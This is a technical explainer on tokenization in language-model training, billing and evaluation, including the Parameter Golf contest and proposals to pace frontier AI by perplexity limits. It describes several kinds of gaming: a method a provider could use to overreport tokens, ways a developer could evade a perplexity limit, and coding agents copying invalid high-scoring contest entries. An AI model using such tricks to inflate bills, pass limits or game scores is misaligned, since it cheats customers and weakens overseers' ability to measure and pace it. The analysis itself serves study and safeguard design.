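The team behind Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research project for training agents, named this problem retokenization drift. They described it in *No More Retokenization Drift*, an October 2025 post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. In their example, the model writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, but the trainer's tokenizer splits it into HAV + ING.

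The text itself can also change for two reasons. Software may convert a tool call into a data object and back, which can alter the call's spacing or fix its syntax errors. Training then never penalises the model for those errors. The generating program and the trainer may also use different chat templates, which are the rules for turning a conversation into a single string.

The vLLM blog post attributes unstable training to retokenization drift but gives no measurements. Numerical error could also explain an unstable run. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the programs used for generation and training can compute different probabilities for the same token with the same model, and that the difference reaches 1.0 in extreme cases. Engineers can reduce the effect of this error with importance sampling, which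 weights each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. The vLLM post argues that this weighting cannot correct retokenization drift.

Dong and Qin proved a related result for a simplified model. Suppose a model can write aa, ab, ba or bb, and has just earned a reward for ab. If each string is one token, the update raises ab and lowers the other three, with the largest reductions for the most probable. This changes the ratio of ba to bb unless they were equally probable. If each letter is one token, the update changes the probabilities for the first letter and for the letter after a, but not for the letter after b, so the ratio of ba to bb stays the same. Only weights of zero make the two updates agree.

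They also measured the effect in real networks. Starting from the same model, they computed one update from a batch of eight sampled answers and another from the same answers with some tokens split in two. They divided the distance between these updates by the typical distance between updates from two different batches. For a model with half a billion parameters learning three-digit addition, splitting one random token per answer, or about one in 25, gave a ratio of 0.556. Splitting the earliest possible token gave 0.715, and splitting the latest gave 0.433. Splitting a third of all tokens gave 0.945. The differences between the original and split-token updates pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a training run instead of averaging out.

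However, tokens rarely change this often in practice. Dong and Qin took answers from four models, converted them to text and back to tokens, and found changes in up to 5.2% of answers but at most 0.08% of tokens. Their smallest experimental dose was 3%, nearly 40 times as high. The real changes also mostly merged tokens, while the experiment split them.

In a separate test, they trained 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of answers to GSM8K problems. One model in each pair trained on the tokens as sampled, and the other trained on the same answers with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead over all 18 was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8), so the average effect could be zero. Changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. At the rates found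 in the audit, which are over 100 times lower, any effect on single-turn maths training would be very hard to detect.

Drift could be a bigger problem for agents because theirs often changes the text as well as the tokens. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases in which software rebuilt a tool call, and the text changed in all nine. Their measurements of the updates don't cover these text changes.

### Passing the tokens through

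The fix is to keep the original tokens. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has been able to return token IDs along with the text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The trainer keeps a running list of the tokens the model sampled. It converts them to text only to find tool calls, then adds the tokens of each tool's reply to the list.

Developers have reasons to keep the original tokens even if drift reduces accuracy only slightly. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, calls this critical for asynchronous training, in which pieces of an answer reach the trainer before the whole attempt is finished. Each reward then has to match the right action, and splitting the text into tokens again can shift the positions. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) adds that a programming task with 30 to 50 turns can become one continuous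 training sample instead of 30 to 50 overlapping ones, which reduces the computation needed to train on it by about a factor of ten.

This repair is limited when an agent shortens its own history by replacing earlier turns with a summary, because the model's later choices then depend on a prompt it never wrote. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last such edit as fixed input and training only on what follows. That may leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

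Training on exact tokens also doesn't guarantee that the model will see the same format in deployment. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or a trailing space in the deployed chat template can seriously degrade a trained model. The model's developers therefore check after every generation step that the deployed template reproduces the training text exactly.

### Paying by the token

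Unlike anyone in these training examples, companies that sell access to language models can profit from a longer segmentation, because they usually charge a fixed price per token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses the incentive this pricing creates. Suppose a model answers a question with "Damascus", generated as two tokens, Dam + ascus. The customer sees only the word, so the provider can report and charge for four tokens, Da + ma + s + cus. This doubles its revenue without changing the cost of generating the answer.

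Competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport tokens. A provider that advertises half the usual price per token and reports twice as many tokens earns as much per answer as an honest rival, and the lower advertised price attracts customers.

One possible defence is to make providers publish the probability of each token. Many providers use top-p sampling, which allows only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of p. A customer could then contest any reported sequence that includes an excluded token. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest sequence that contains only allowed tokens is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

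A dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest sequence. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens and reports the result if it is plausible, or the true sequence if it isn't. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, at a setting that made the model's choices unusually random. The program could overcharge by up to 11.2% at p = 0.99, 1.8% at p = 0.95 and 0.28% at p = 0.90. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of the plausibility checks. The researchers do not accuse any company of doing this.

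Even when a provider bills honestly by the token, identical outputs can have different prices. Chatzi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate the same sentence into German repeatedly. Two of the translations were identical, but one took 26 tokens and the other 28, a price difference of 7.7%. The largest differences they found between identical German outputs were about 15%. They also saw such differences with commercial models, and more often in languages such as Turkish and Swahili.

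Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging per character so that a provider never gains by misreporting tokens. This requires any two token sequences that spell the same text to cost the same. In their model, every single character is also a token, so the price of "Dam" must equal the combined prices of "D", "a" and "m". Otherwise, the provider would report whichever version cost more. A bill that adds up separate token prices therefore removes the incentive to misreport only if it is a sum of character prices. If all characters cost the same, this means a flat price per character.

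A provider that switches to charging per character can keep its average profit margin by multiplying its old price per token by the average number of tokens per character. For example, $9 per million tokens at 4.5 characters per token becomes $2 per million characters. The margin then varies from answer to answer, because the provider's costs still depend on tokens. If the average margin is 20%, a million tokens cost $7.20 to generate, and an answer loses money if it has fewer than 3.6 characters per token. At the 1.33 characters per token that Ren and colleagues cite for Chinese, a million tokens would bring in $2.66.

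In the experiment by Artola Velasco and colleagues, a provider that had a 20% margin under token pricing still made a profit on 92.4% of Llama's answers after switching to pricing per character. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as those to non-English prompts. Their theorem would allow a higher price for Chinese characters than for Latin letters, which could reduce these losses. But no price per character stops a provider from making its model more verbose, since users would still pay more for longer answers.

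Here the provider has the incentive to inflate the token count. When it does, the model has already written its answer, and the false report changes neither the model nor its reward. Billing per token would create a gap for a policy to exploit only if someone trained the model on the resulting revenue or on a similar token count.

### Non-standard sequences after training

Training can teach a model to write in smaller tokens. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to use about 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens as the standard encoding of their own text, with little loss of accuracy. The models learned this by imitating fragmented examples, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would produce the same habit.

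Without such training, the rate depends heavily on the model and the language. In the audit by Dong and Qin, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote non-standard sequences in 4 to 5% of its GSM8K answers, while the three larger models stayed below 0.4%. Chatzi and colleagues found rates of 5 to 29% for two open-weight models writing German. When an OpenAI model split the first occurrence of a German word in a non-standard way, it split every later occurrence in the same answer the same way in 88% of cases.

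Other work tests how well models read unusual segmentations. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models that had only been pretrained to predict ordinary text could not coherently continue a prompt split into single characters. They gained most of this ability in supervised fine-tuning, where they imitate example answers. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that one model's success on programming problems whose prompts had been split into different tokens also rose sharply after pretraining, mainly during supervised fine-tuning. This may affect what models write, because a model has to read its own earlier tokens to continue. If it can read an unusual segmentation without confusion, that segmentation is less likely to spoil the answer, and a reward for correct answers would do little to discourage it.

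A developer can also block, at each step, every token that would make the sequence non-standard. Each text then has only one possible token sequence, so a policy can no longer change the token count without changing the text. When Chatzi and colleagues did this, Llama's accuracy on German maths problems stayed at 37% and Qwen's went from 63% to 62%, well within the margin of error. Translation scores fell by about 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1.

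## Bytes and tokens: scoring language models by bits per byte

Before developers reward a language model for its answers, they train it to predict the next token of ordinary text. They score it on how well it predicts text it has not seen. This score involves two units, because the model predicts tokens but the text has a fixed number of bytes.

The model cannot exploit this mismatch because the tokenizer has already split the test text, which fixes the number of bytes per token. But a developer who picks the tokenizer can change that number, and so can a program that searches for a better tokenizer.

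### From loss per token to bits per byte

Suppose a test text has T tokens and B bytes. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next at some position, its loss there is −ln p nats. The loss is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 1/2, and 6.9 nats for 1/1,000. The loss per token, L, is the average over all T positions.

One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so the model spends L / ln 2 bits per token. Multiplying by T gives the total for the text, and dividing by B gives

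bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (T / B).

A lower score is better. A compression technique called arithmetic coding can use the model's predictions to store the text in almost exactly that many bits per byte. A byte holds 8 bits, so a model that scores 1.2 can shrink a file to about 15% of its original length.

Researchers adopted bits per byte because loss per token favours small vocabularies. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) illustrates this with models that have learned nothing and give each of the V tokens in their vocabulary the same probability. Such a model's loss per token is ln V, so the model with the smallest vocabulary has the lowest loss.

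Loss per token is also misleading when comparing trained models with different vocabularies. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. If two models with these vocabularies both score 1.1 bits per byte, they compress text equally well. But the first has a loss of 1.83 nats per token and the second has a loss of 2.82, because the second model's tokens cover more text on average.

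### Parameter Golf

From 18 March to 30 April 2026, OpenAI held an open contest called Parameter Golf. Participants competed for the lowest bits per byte on a fixed sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the model's weights and training code could take up at most 16 MB together, and training could last at most ten minutes on eight H100 AI processors. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority of them mentioned using coding agents.

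Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed the submissions and found that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 over the contest. Individual techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1%. A program that counts 4% too many bytes lowers the score by almost 4% with no change to the model, which is a larger effect than most individual techniques had.

Participants could replace the tokenizer, and a larger vocabulary was one of the more successful changes. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens made the average token about 50% longer. If the longer tokens had been as easy to predict, the score would have fallen by 35%. But they are harder to predict, and the larger vocabulary uses more of the 16 MB. Submissions with 8,192 tokens scored 0.115 better on average, but part of that difference comes from other improvements made around the same time.

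The contest's instructions told anyone who changed the tokenizer to prove that the score was still correct, since bugs "may unjustly improve your score".

### The Scylla dispute

Participants entered the contest through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code repository that others can review. On 30 March, *Record* (simon-marcus, 2026) introduced Scylla, a 998-token tokenizer found by automated search. The entry reported 1.0806 bits per byte, compared with 1.1194 for the accepted leader.

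Scylla's scoring code looked up the length of each token in a table and added up the lengths. By the next day, two reviewers had found that the total was too high, and one of them traced it to two kinds of token:

- 27 tokens each stood for a single raw byte. Decoded alone, such a byte turns into the symbol that software shows for unreadable text, which takes three bytes in UTF-8. The table therefore credited each of these tokens with 3 bytes instead of 1.
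- 38 tokens deleted the space at the start of the token after them. When one of them came before " he" and also capitalised it, the result was "He", with 2 bytes, but the table still counted 3.

On the full test text, the table gave 157.3 million bytes, 4.13% more than the true 151.1 million. Correcting the count raised the score to about 1.126, which was worse than the leader's. The counting error was larger than the 3.5% improvement the entry had claimed.

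The author closed the entry, but another entry had reused the token-length table with a different model and reported a score of 0.949. In *Non-record*, andrewbaggio1 retrained that entry's model with the lengths of the 27 single-byte tokens corrected and got 1.129. The table below compares the two runs, with bytes per token and total bytes calculated from the reported losses and scores.

| | Entry | Rerun |
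|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the test text | 62.4 million | 62.6 million |
| Loss per token | 1.928 nats | 1.916 nats |
| Bits per token | 2.78 | 2.76 |
| Bytes per token | 2.93 | 2.45 |
| Total bytes | 183 million | 153 million |
| Bits per byte | 0.949 | 1.129 |

The two models predicted tokens almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference comes from the bytes. The audit attributes 0.133 of the 0.180 gap (74%) to byte accounting, 0.037 to differences in where the text and its tokens begin and end, and 0.010 to model quality. Its summary gives 93% for byte accounting, which is roughly the share of the first two combined.

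The audit does not fully explain the gap, though the conclusion that the entry did not beat 1.0 still holds. With the 157 million bytes that the reviewer had measured for the faulty table, the entry would have scored about 1.10. To score 0.949, it must have divided by about 25 million more bytes, whose source the audit does not identify. The rerun changed more than the table, because it also prepared the test text again from the original documents. The rerun's byte total is still slightly above 151 million, perhaps because it left the 38 space-deleting tokens uncorrected.

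Scylla's author withdrew the original version. The corrected release, *Using Scylla*, describes a second fault that the table had hidden. The original tokenizer could not represent every byte, so the text it encoded differed from the official test text. After an early repair attempt, 13 of 200 sampled documents still changed when they were encoded and decoded, mostly because of characters such as the Turkish dotted İ. The final tokenizer has a token for every possible byte, and the byte count is 151,080,891 whether it is taken from the source text, the decoded text or the table. This tokenizer splits the test text into 64.9 million tokens, compared with 62.0 million for the contest's standard tokenizer. *Using Scylla* does not claim a record.

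There is no sign that anyone planned this counting error. The author had published the table, asked for scrutiny and fixed the fault. But a contest can still reward accidental errors, because a miscount that lowers an entry's score moves it up the rankings, where people are more likely to copy it than if the miscount had raised its score. An automated search for tokenizers can favour a faulty table in the same way, but the reviewers did not test whether this had happened in the search that produced Scylla.

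### Copied mistakes

At least four other entries had started building on Scylla before the corrected version came out. OpenAI also reports that, across the contest, when an invalid submission scored unusually well, other participants' agents sometimes copied the idea and kept working on it. On some days, hundreds of submissions arrived, too many for the organisers to inspect by hand, so they built a bot to flag suspicious ones for human review.

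Some scores were invalid for reasons unrelated to bytes. OpenAI's *Pull requests* page lists two entries from 27 March with claimed scores of 0.0881 and 0.00000035. At the second score, all 151 million bytes of the test text would fit in 53 bits. Both entries used n-gram methods, which predict a token from what followed the same few tokens earlier. In *Return to the Competition*, the participant anthonymaio writes that the organisers banned n-gram caching that day, which put his own score of 0.9642 at risk. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected that information about the test text had leaked into those entries.

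The byte error recurred in another form at the end of the contest. A tokenizer called CaseOps stores capital letters as separate marks, so that "The" and "the" can share a token. The marks take three bytes each but do not appear in the original text. Its designer therefore kept a separate file with the original byte counts, and later entries used it. *Record* (anmarhindi, 2026) instead divided by the length of the converted text, which was 164.6 million bytes rather than 151.1 million. This lowered its score from 1.0672 to 0.9796. The best accepted score at the time was 1.0611, so the corrected entry did not set a record.

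A participant found the error by comparing two parts of the entry's code, which used different byte counts to score the same tokens. The author published a correction the next day. The entry's new technique had improved the score by 0.034, not by the 0.122 first reported.

This entry also shows why the contest could not have used loss per token. Its loss was 2.34 nats per token, worse than the Scylla rerun's 1.92, but it did better in bits per byte, with 1.067 to the rerun's 1.129.

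### Untrained models do not tie

Even with the right byte count, a developer can improve the score by changing the tokenizer alone. Schaeffer and Koyejo demonstrate this with the same untrained models that discredited loss per token. A model that gives V tokens equal probability spends log₂V bits on each, so its score is

log₂V × (T / B).

A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two changes usually don't cancel. With the vocabularies from Parameter Golf, the model with 1,024 tokens uses 10 bits for every 2.4 bytes and scores 4.17 bits per byte. The model with 8,192 tokens uses 13 bits for every 3.7 bytes and scores 3.51. Although neither model has learned anything, their scores differ by about four times the improvement made over the whole contest.

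For an untrained model, doubling the vocabulary from V tokens adds one bit per token, so bits per byte fall only if the average token's length grows by more than a fraction 1/log₂V. That is 10% at 1,024 tokens and about 7% at 24,000. With byte-pair encoding on English web text, tokens stop growing fast enough at around 24,000, so the score is lowest there. For other kinds of text, the best size ranges from 504 tokens for Hindi to 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was still falling at 1.05 million tokens, the largest vocabulary tested.

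How the vocabulary is built also affects the score. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding, can merge pieces of neighbouring words into one token. On English, an untrained model scores 0.88 bits per byte lower with a published SuperBPE tokenizer than with the ordinary version, when both have 200,000 tokens.

Trained models need not differ by these amounts, because training quickly teaches a model that some tokens are much more common than others. Whether the advantage is a fault also depends on the purpose of the score. A tokenizer built from English text contains information about which strings are common in English, and that should count if the purpose is to compress English. A better tokenizer was also a legitimate improvement in Parameter Golf, where the goal was the lowest score within a size limit. But if the purpose is to measure how much a network has learned, the score is misleading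 because it includes the tokenizer's contribution.

### Bits per byte and task scores

A better score in bits per byte also doesn't guarantee better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, by the letter of the correct option. Bits per byte ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 across vocabularies, but accuracy was 22.95% for all of them because the models always picked the first option.

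The comparison of trained models used 85 copies of one network, which another researcher had trained on the same documents, each with a different tokenizer. It compared each model's bits per byte on the text of a test with its result on that test. If lower bits per byte meant a better model, the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.30 for GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for a test of grammar. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the results.

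The tests were noisy, which weakens any correlation. On each one, results varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. Model size also varied with the tokenizer, from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters. Because these correlations concern differences between tokenizers, they don't show that bits per byte is a poor guide when a developer improves a model and keeps its tokenizer.

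The link is weak partly because bits per byte measures things that accuracy ignores. Suppose the question asks which safety equipment keeps out mould spores, and the correct option is "breathing mask". The model's score gets worse with the chance that it would have written something other than one of the four options, and with the chance that it would have chosen a wrong option from the four. Only the second chance affects accuracy. In the 49 trained models that Schaeffer and Koyejo examined, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first.

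*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) identifies a further reason, which applies even when the tokenizer stays the same. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token, and it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10.

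### Why no score has every desired property

Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties that a fair score would have:

- Only a model that predicts the true probabilities gets the best score.
- Models that make the same predictions about text get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.
- Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers.

They prove that no score has all three properties. To sketch the argument, take two tokenizers, A and B, whose untrained models make different predictions about text. Suppose the test text comes from a source that exactly matches the predictions of A's untrained model. By the first property, that model gets the best possible score. By the second, a model that uses tokenizer B but makes the same predictions must get the same score. B's untrained model makes different predictions, so it must score worse, but the third property requires the two untrained models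 to tie.

Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. Another score, unigram-normalised loss, divides the probability of each token by how common the token is. This removes the advantage from token frequencies but gives different scores to the same predictions under different tokenizers. An earlier study reported a correlation of 0.989 between the two scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo traced this to a confounding factor, and without it the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary for a model of a given size also depends on which of the two scores is used.

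### Limiting frontier models by their loss

The choice of unit became relevant to AI policy in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress for AI developers (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

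OpenAI also published its own results as log-perplexity, which is the loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further large changes in ability at around 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterward.

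OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes the measure as how well a model predicts the next word fragment, which makes it a loss per token. In that case, a new tokenizer could move the curve without any change in how well the models compress code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this concern about the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

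The effect could be large compared with the slow part of the curve. If a new tokenizer fitted 5% more bytes into each token and compression stayed the same, the loss per token would rise by 5%. A loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier pace. It is unclear how much the switch affected OpenAI's code sample. In Yesilyurt's comparison of OpenAI's tokenizers, an English passage took the same number of tokens with the old tokenizer as with the new.

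Anthropic replied by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A loss of 0.70 could therefore mean different levels of ability at different companies, and a common limit would need a shared text and a shared unit.

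Participants in Parameter Golf wanted a low score, but a developer near a limit on how low the loss may go would want to raise the score without making the model less capable. If the limit applied to loss per token, the developer could do this by using longer tokens. A model at 0.68, just past a limit of 0.70, would score 0.71 with tokens that are 5% longer and equally good compression. Measuring bits per byte would prevent this, although developers could still raise the score somewhat through their choice of vocabulary.

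No choice of unit would prevent cruder tricks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. They expect auditors to notice anything this blatant but are less sure auditors would catch subtler changes, such as an odd tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token.

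oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's three objections. Developers can move the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. Loss also misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. And a limit on loss alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Anthropic's figures support the second objection. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149). Three versions of Claude Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their index scores range from 130 to 140.

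Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). A limit would then at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit forced those companies to focus entirely on the later stages of training.

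Larsen and colleagues accept that the proposal is incomplete and that developers could game it, but they support it as a first standard that could be tightened over time. They think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. Kaplan wants to combine loss with other measures, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. His post also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's proposal instead leaves each company to score itself on its own code.

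## Answers and tokens: one reward spread over many actions

A language model in training usually gets one reward for a whole answer, although it chose each of the answer's hundreds or thousands of tokens. On a maths problem, for example, a program checks the final result and returns 1 or 0. The training algorithm must turn this number into an update for every token. Some ways of doing this make answers longer or shorter during training, even if the reward is correct and ignores length.

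### How GRPO updates each token

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an algorithm can make an answer more likely by raising the probability of each token in it. The reward doesn't indicate which tokens made the answer good or bad, so a comma gets the same weight as the step that solved the problem. Training still works because it averages over many answers. If a token appears equally often in good and bad answers, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel out.

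GRPO, the algorithm in the run that ended in random numbers, samples a group of G answers to each question and gives answer i an advantage Aᵢ, which is its reward standardised within the group. If half of the answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Leaving aside the KL penalty, GRPO then maximises the average over questions of

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min[ wᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ],

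where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i.

The formula needs the ratio wᵢₜ because the answers are slightly out of date. Engineers generate a large batch of answers and split it into smaller batches, each of which produces one update. After the first update, the model differs from the version that wrote the remaining answers. The ratio is the probability of token t under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it, so it equals 1 before the first update.

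Clipping stops an update from relying too heavily on old answers. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer gets no further push once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a bad answer gets none once its ratio falls below 0.8.

### The length factor

The factor 1/Tᵢ gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a longer answer gets a weaker push. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000.

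Suppose a model has reached a wrong result after 99 tokens and is equally likely to stop or carry on. In one answer it stops at 100 tokens, and in another it runs to 1,000 and ends with the same wrong result. Dividing a reward of −1 by answer length gives the choice to stop a push of −0.01 and the choice to carry on a push of −0.001. Under the softmax, a push on a choice with probability 0.5 changes that choice's score by half the push and the other choice's score by the same amount in the opposite direction. The short answer therefore raises the score for carrying on by 0.005, while the long answer lowers it by only 0.0005. Without the division by length, the two pushes would cancel.

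Both answers correctly earned a reward of 0. Longer wrong answers don't raise the reward, so the model has no gap to exploit. The drift comes from the step that converts rewards into updates, and a better answer checker would not remove it.

Among correct answers, the same length factor favours short ones, because their tokens get stronger upward pushes. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training on only correct answers should therefore shorten them, and training on only wrong answers should lengthen them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a consistent result for a related fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and wrong answers than when trained on only correct ones. This doesn't prove that the length factor was responsible, since the two runs also learned from different answers. The factor's preference for short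 correct answers may explain why Arora and Zanette's model used 704 fewer tokens per answer without any length penalty, which they attributed to the same kind of averaging.

### Dr. GRPO

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating example answers, wrote longer answers as training went on. In early 2025, many researchers took such growth as a sign of increasing ability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the length factor might have caused some of it.

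Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), replaces Tᵢ with a constant such as the maximum answer length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. With eight answers, for example, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is, so dividing by it gives a question with one correct answer about 50% more weight than a question with four.

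Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With both, answers got longer as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not. On five sets of maths problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of reasoning performance. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length factor, but shorter wrong answers are what we would expect from removing that factor.

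They also found the length factor in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm behind GRPO, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where software packs text into pieces of a fixed length. Dividing by a fixed length only rescales the update. In reinforcement learning, the model controls the length, so the same division changes how much each answer's tokens count.

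The factor affects length more clearly than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* repeated its comparison of correct and wrong training answers without the factor and found the same trends in performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO to anyone whose model writes longer answers without becoming more accurate.

### Averaging over all tokens

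*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed another fix, which adds up the pushes on every token in a group of answers and divides by the group's total number of tokens. The table shows the weights for a group that contains two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1. It leaves out GRPO's division by the number of answers.

| Rule | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 1,000-token answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
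|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO, constant of 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 | −1 |
| DAPO, 1,100 tokens in total | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | −0.09 | −0.91 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number is like changing the training step size. GRPO gives each answer equal weight, and the other two give each token equal weight.

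Yu and colleagues made the change because a model trained with GRPO learns too little from the reasoning in long, good answers. GRPO also penalizes long, bad answers too weakly, and these often contain gibberish and repetition. In their runs, GRPO's averaging led to unhealthy growth in answer length and in the randomness of the model's choices.

On a model with 32 billion parameters, plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. Adding three changes, including an explicit penalty for overlong answers, raised the score to 41%. Averaging over all tokens then raised it to 42%, and discarding questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong raised it to 50%. The test has only 30 questions, so the one-point gain from token averaging is weak evidence of better accuracy. The paper presents stability and healthier growth in answer length as the main benefits of token averaging.

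### When each average works better

Token averaging also introduces a bias, because it gives longer answers more weight. Suppose half of a group's answers are correct and average 500 tokens, and the other half are wrong and average 1,000. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, so the advantages sum to zero across the group. But the wrong answers contain twice as many tokens, so token averaging puts twice as much weight on making them less likely as on making the correct answers more likely.

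In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derived a rule of thumb from this. Token averaging should work better when answers vary widely in length but correct and wrong answers are about equally long. Averaging within each answer first, as GRPO does, should work better when lengths vary little but wrong answers are much longer than correct ones.

They also proposed a compromise that averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers in its group. They trained two models on two sets of maths problems for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy over six maths and programming tests, at its peak and at the end of training.

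| Model and training set | Answer averaging | Token averaging | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, then 34.5% | 36.0%, then 33.6% | 36.3%, then 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, then 31.7% | 35.4%, then 32.9% | 34.2%, then 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, then 44.8% | 48.8%, then 43.6% | 49.3%, then 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, then 46.1% | 48.4%, then 43.5% | 48.8%, then 46.4% |

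Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits the 7B model, whose answers varied more in length, and answer averaging suits the 1.7B model, whose wrong answers were longer relative to its correct ones. The results support this only weakly. On DAPO-17k, the 7B model ended slightly worse with token averaging, and most of the gaps between the two methods are around a point. Two models are also too few for a general rule. The clearest pattern is that token averaging lost more accuracy after its peak than answer averaging did in three of the four settings, and about as much in the fourth.

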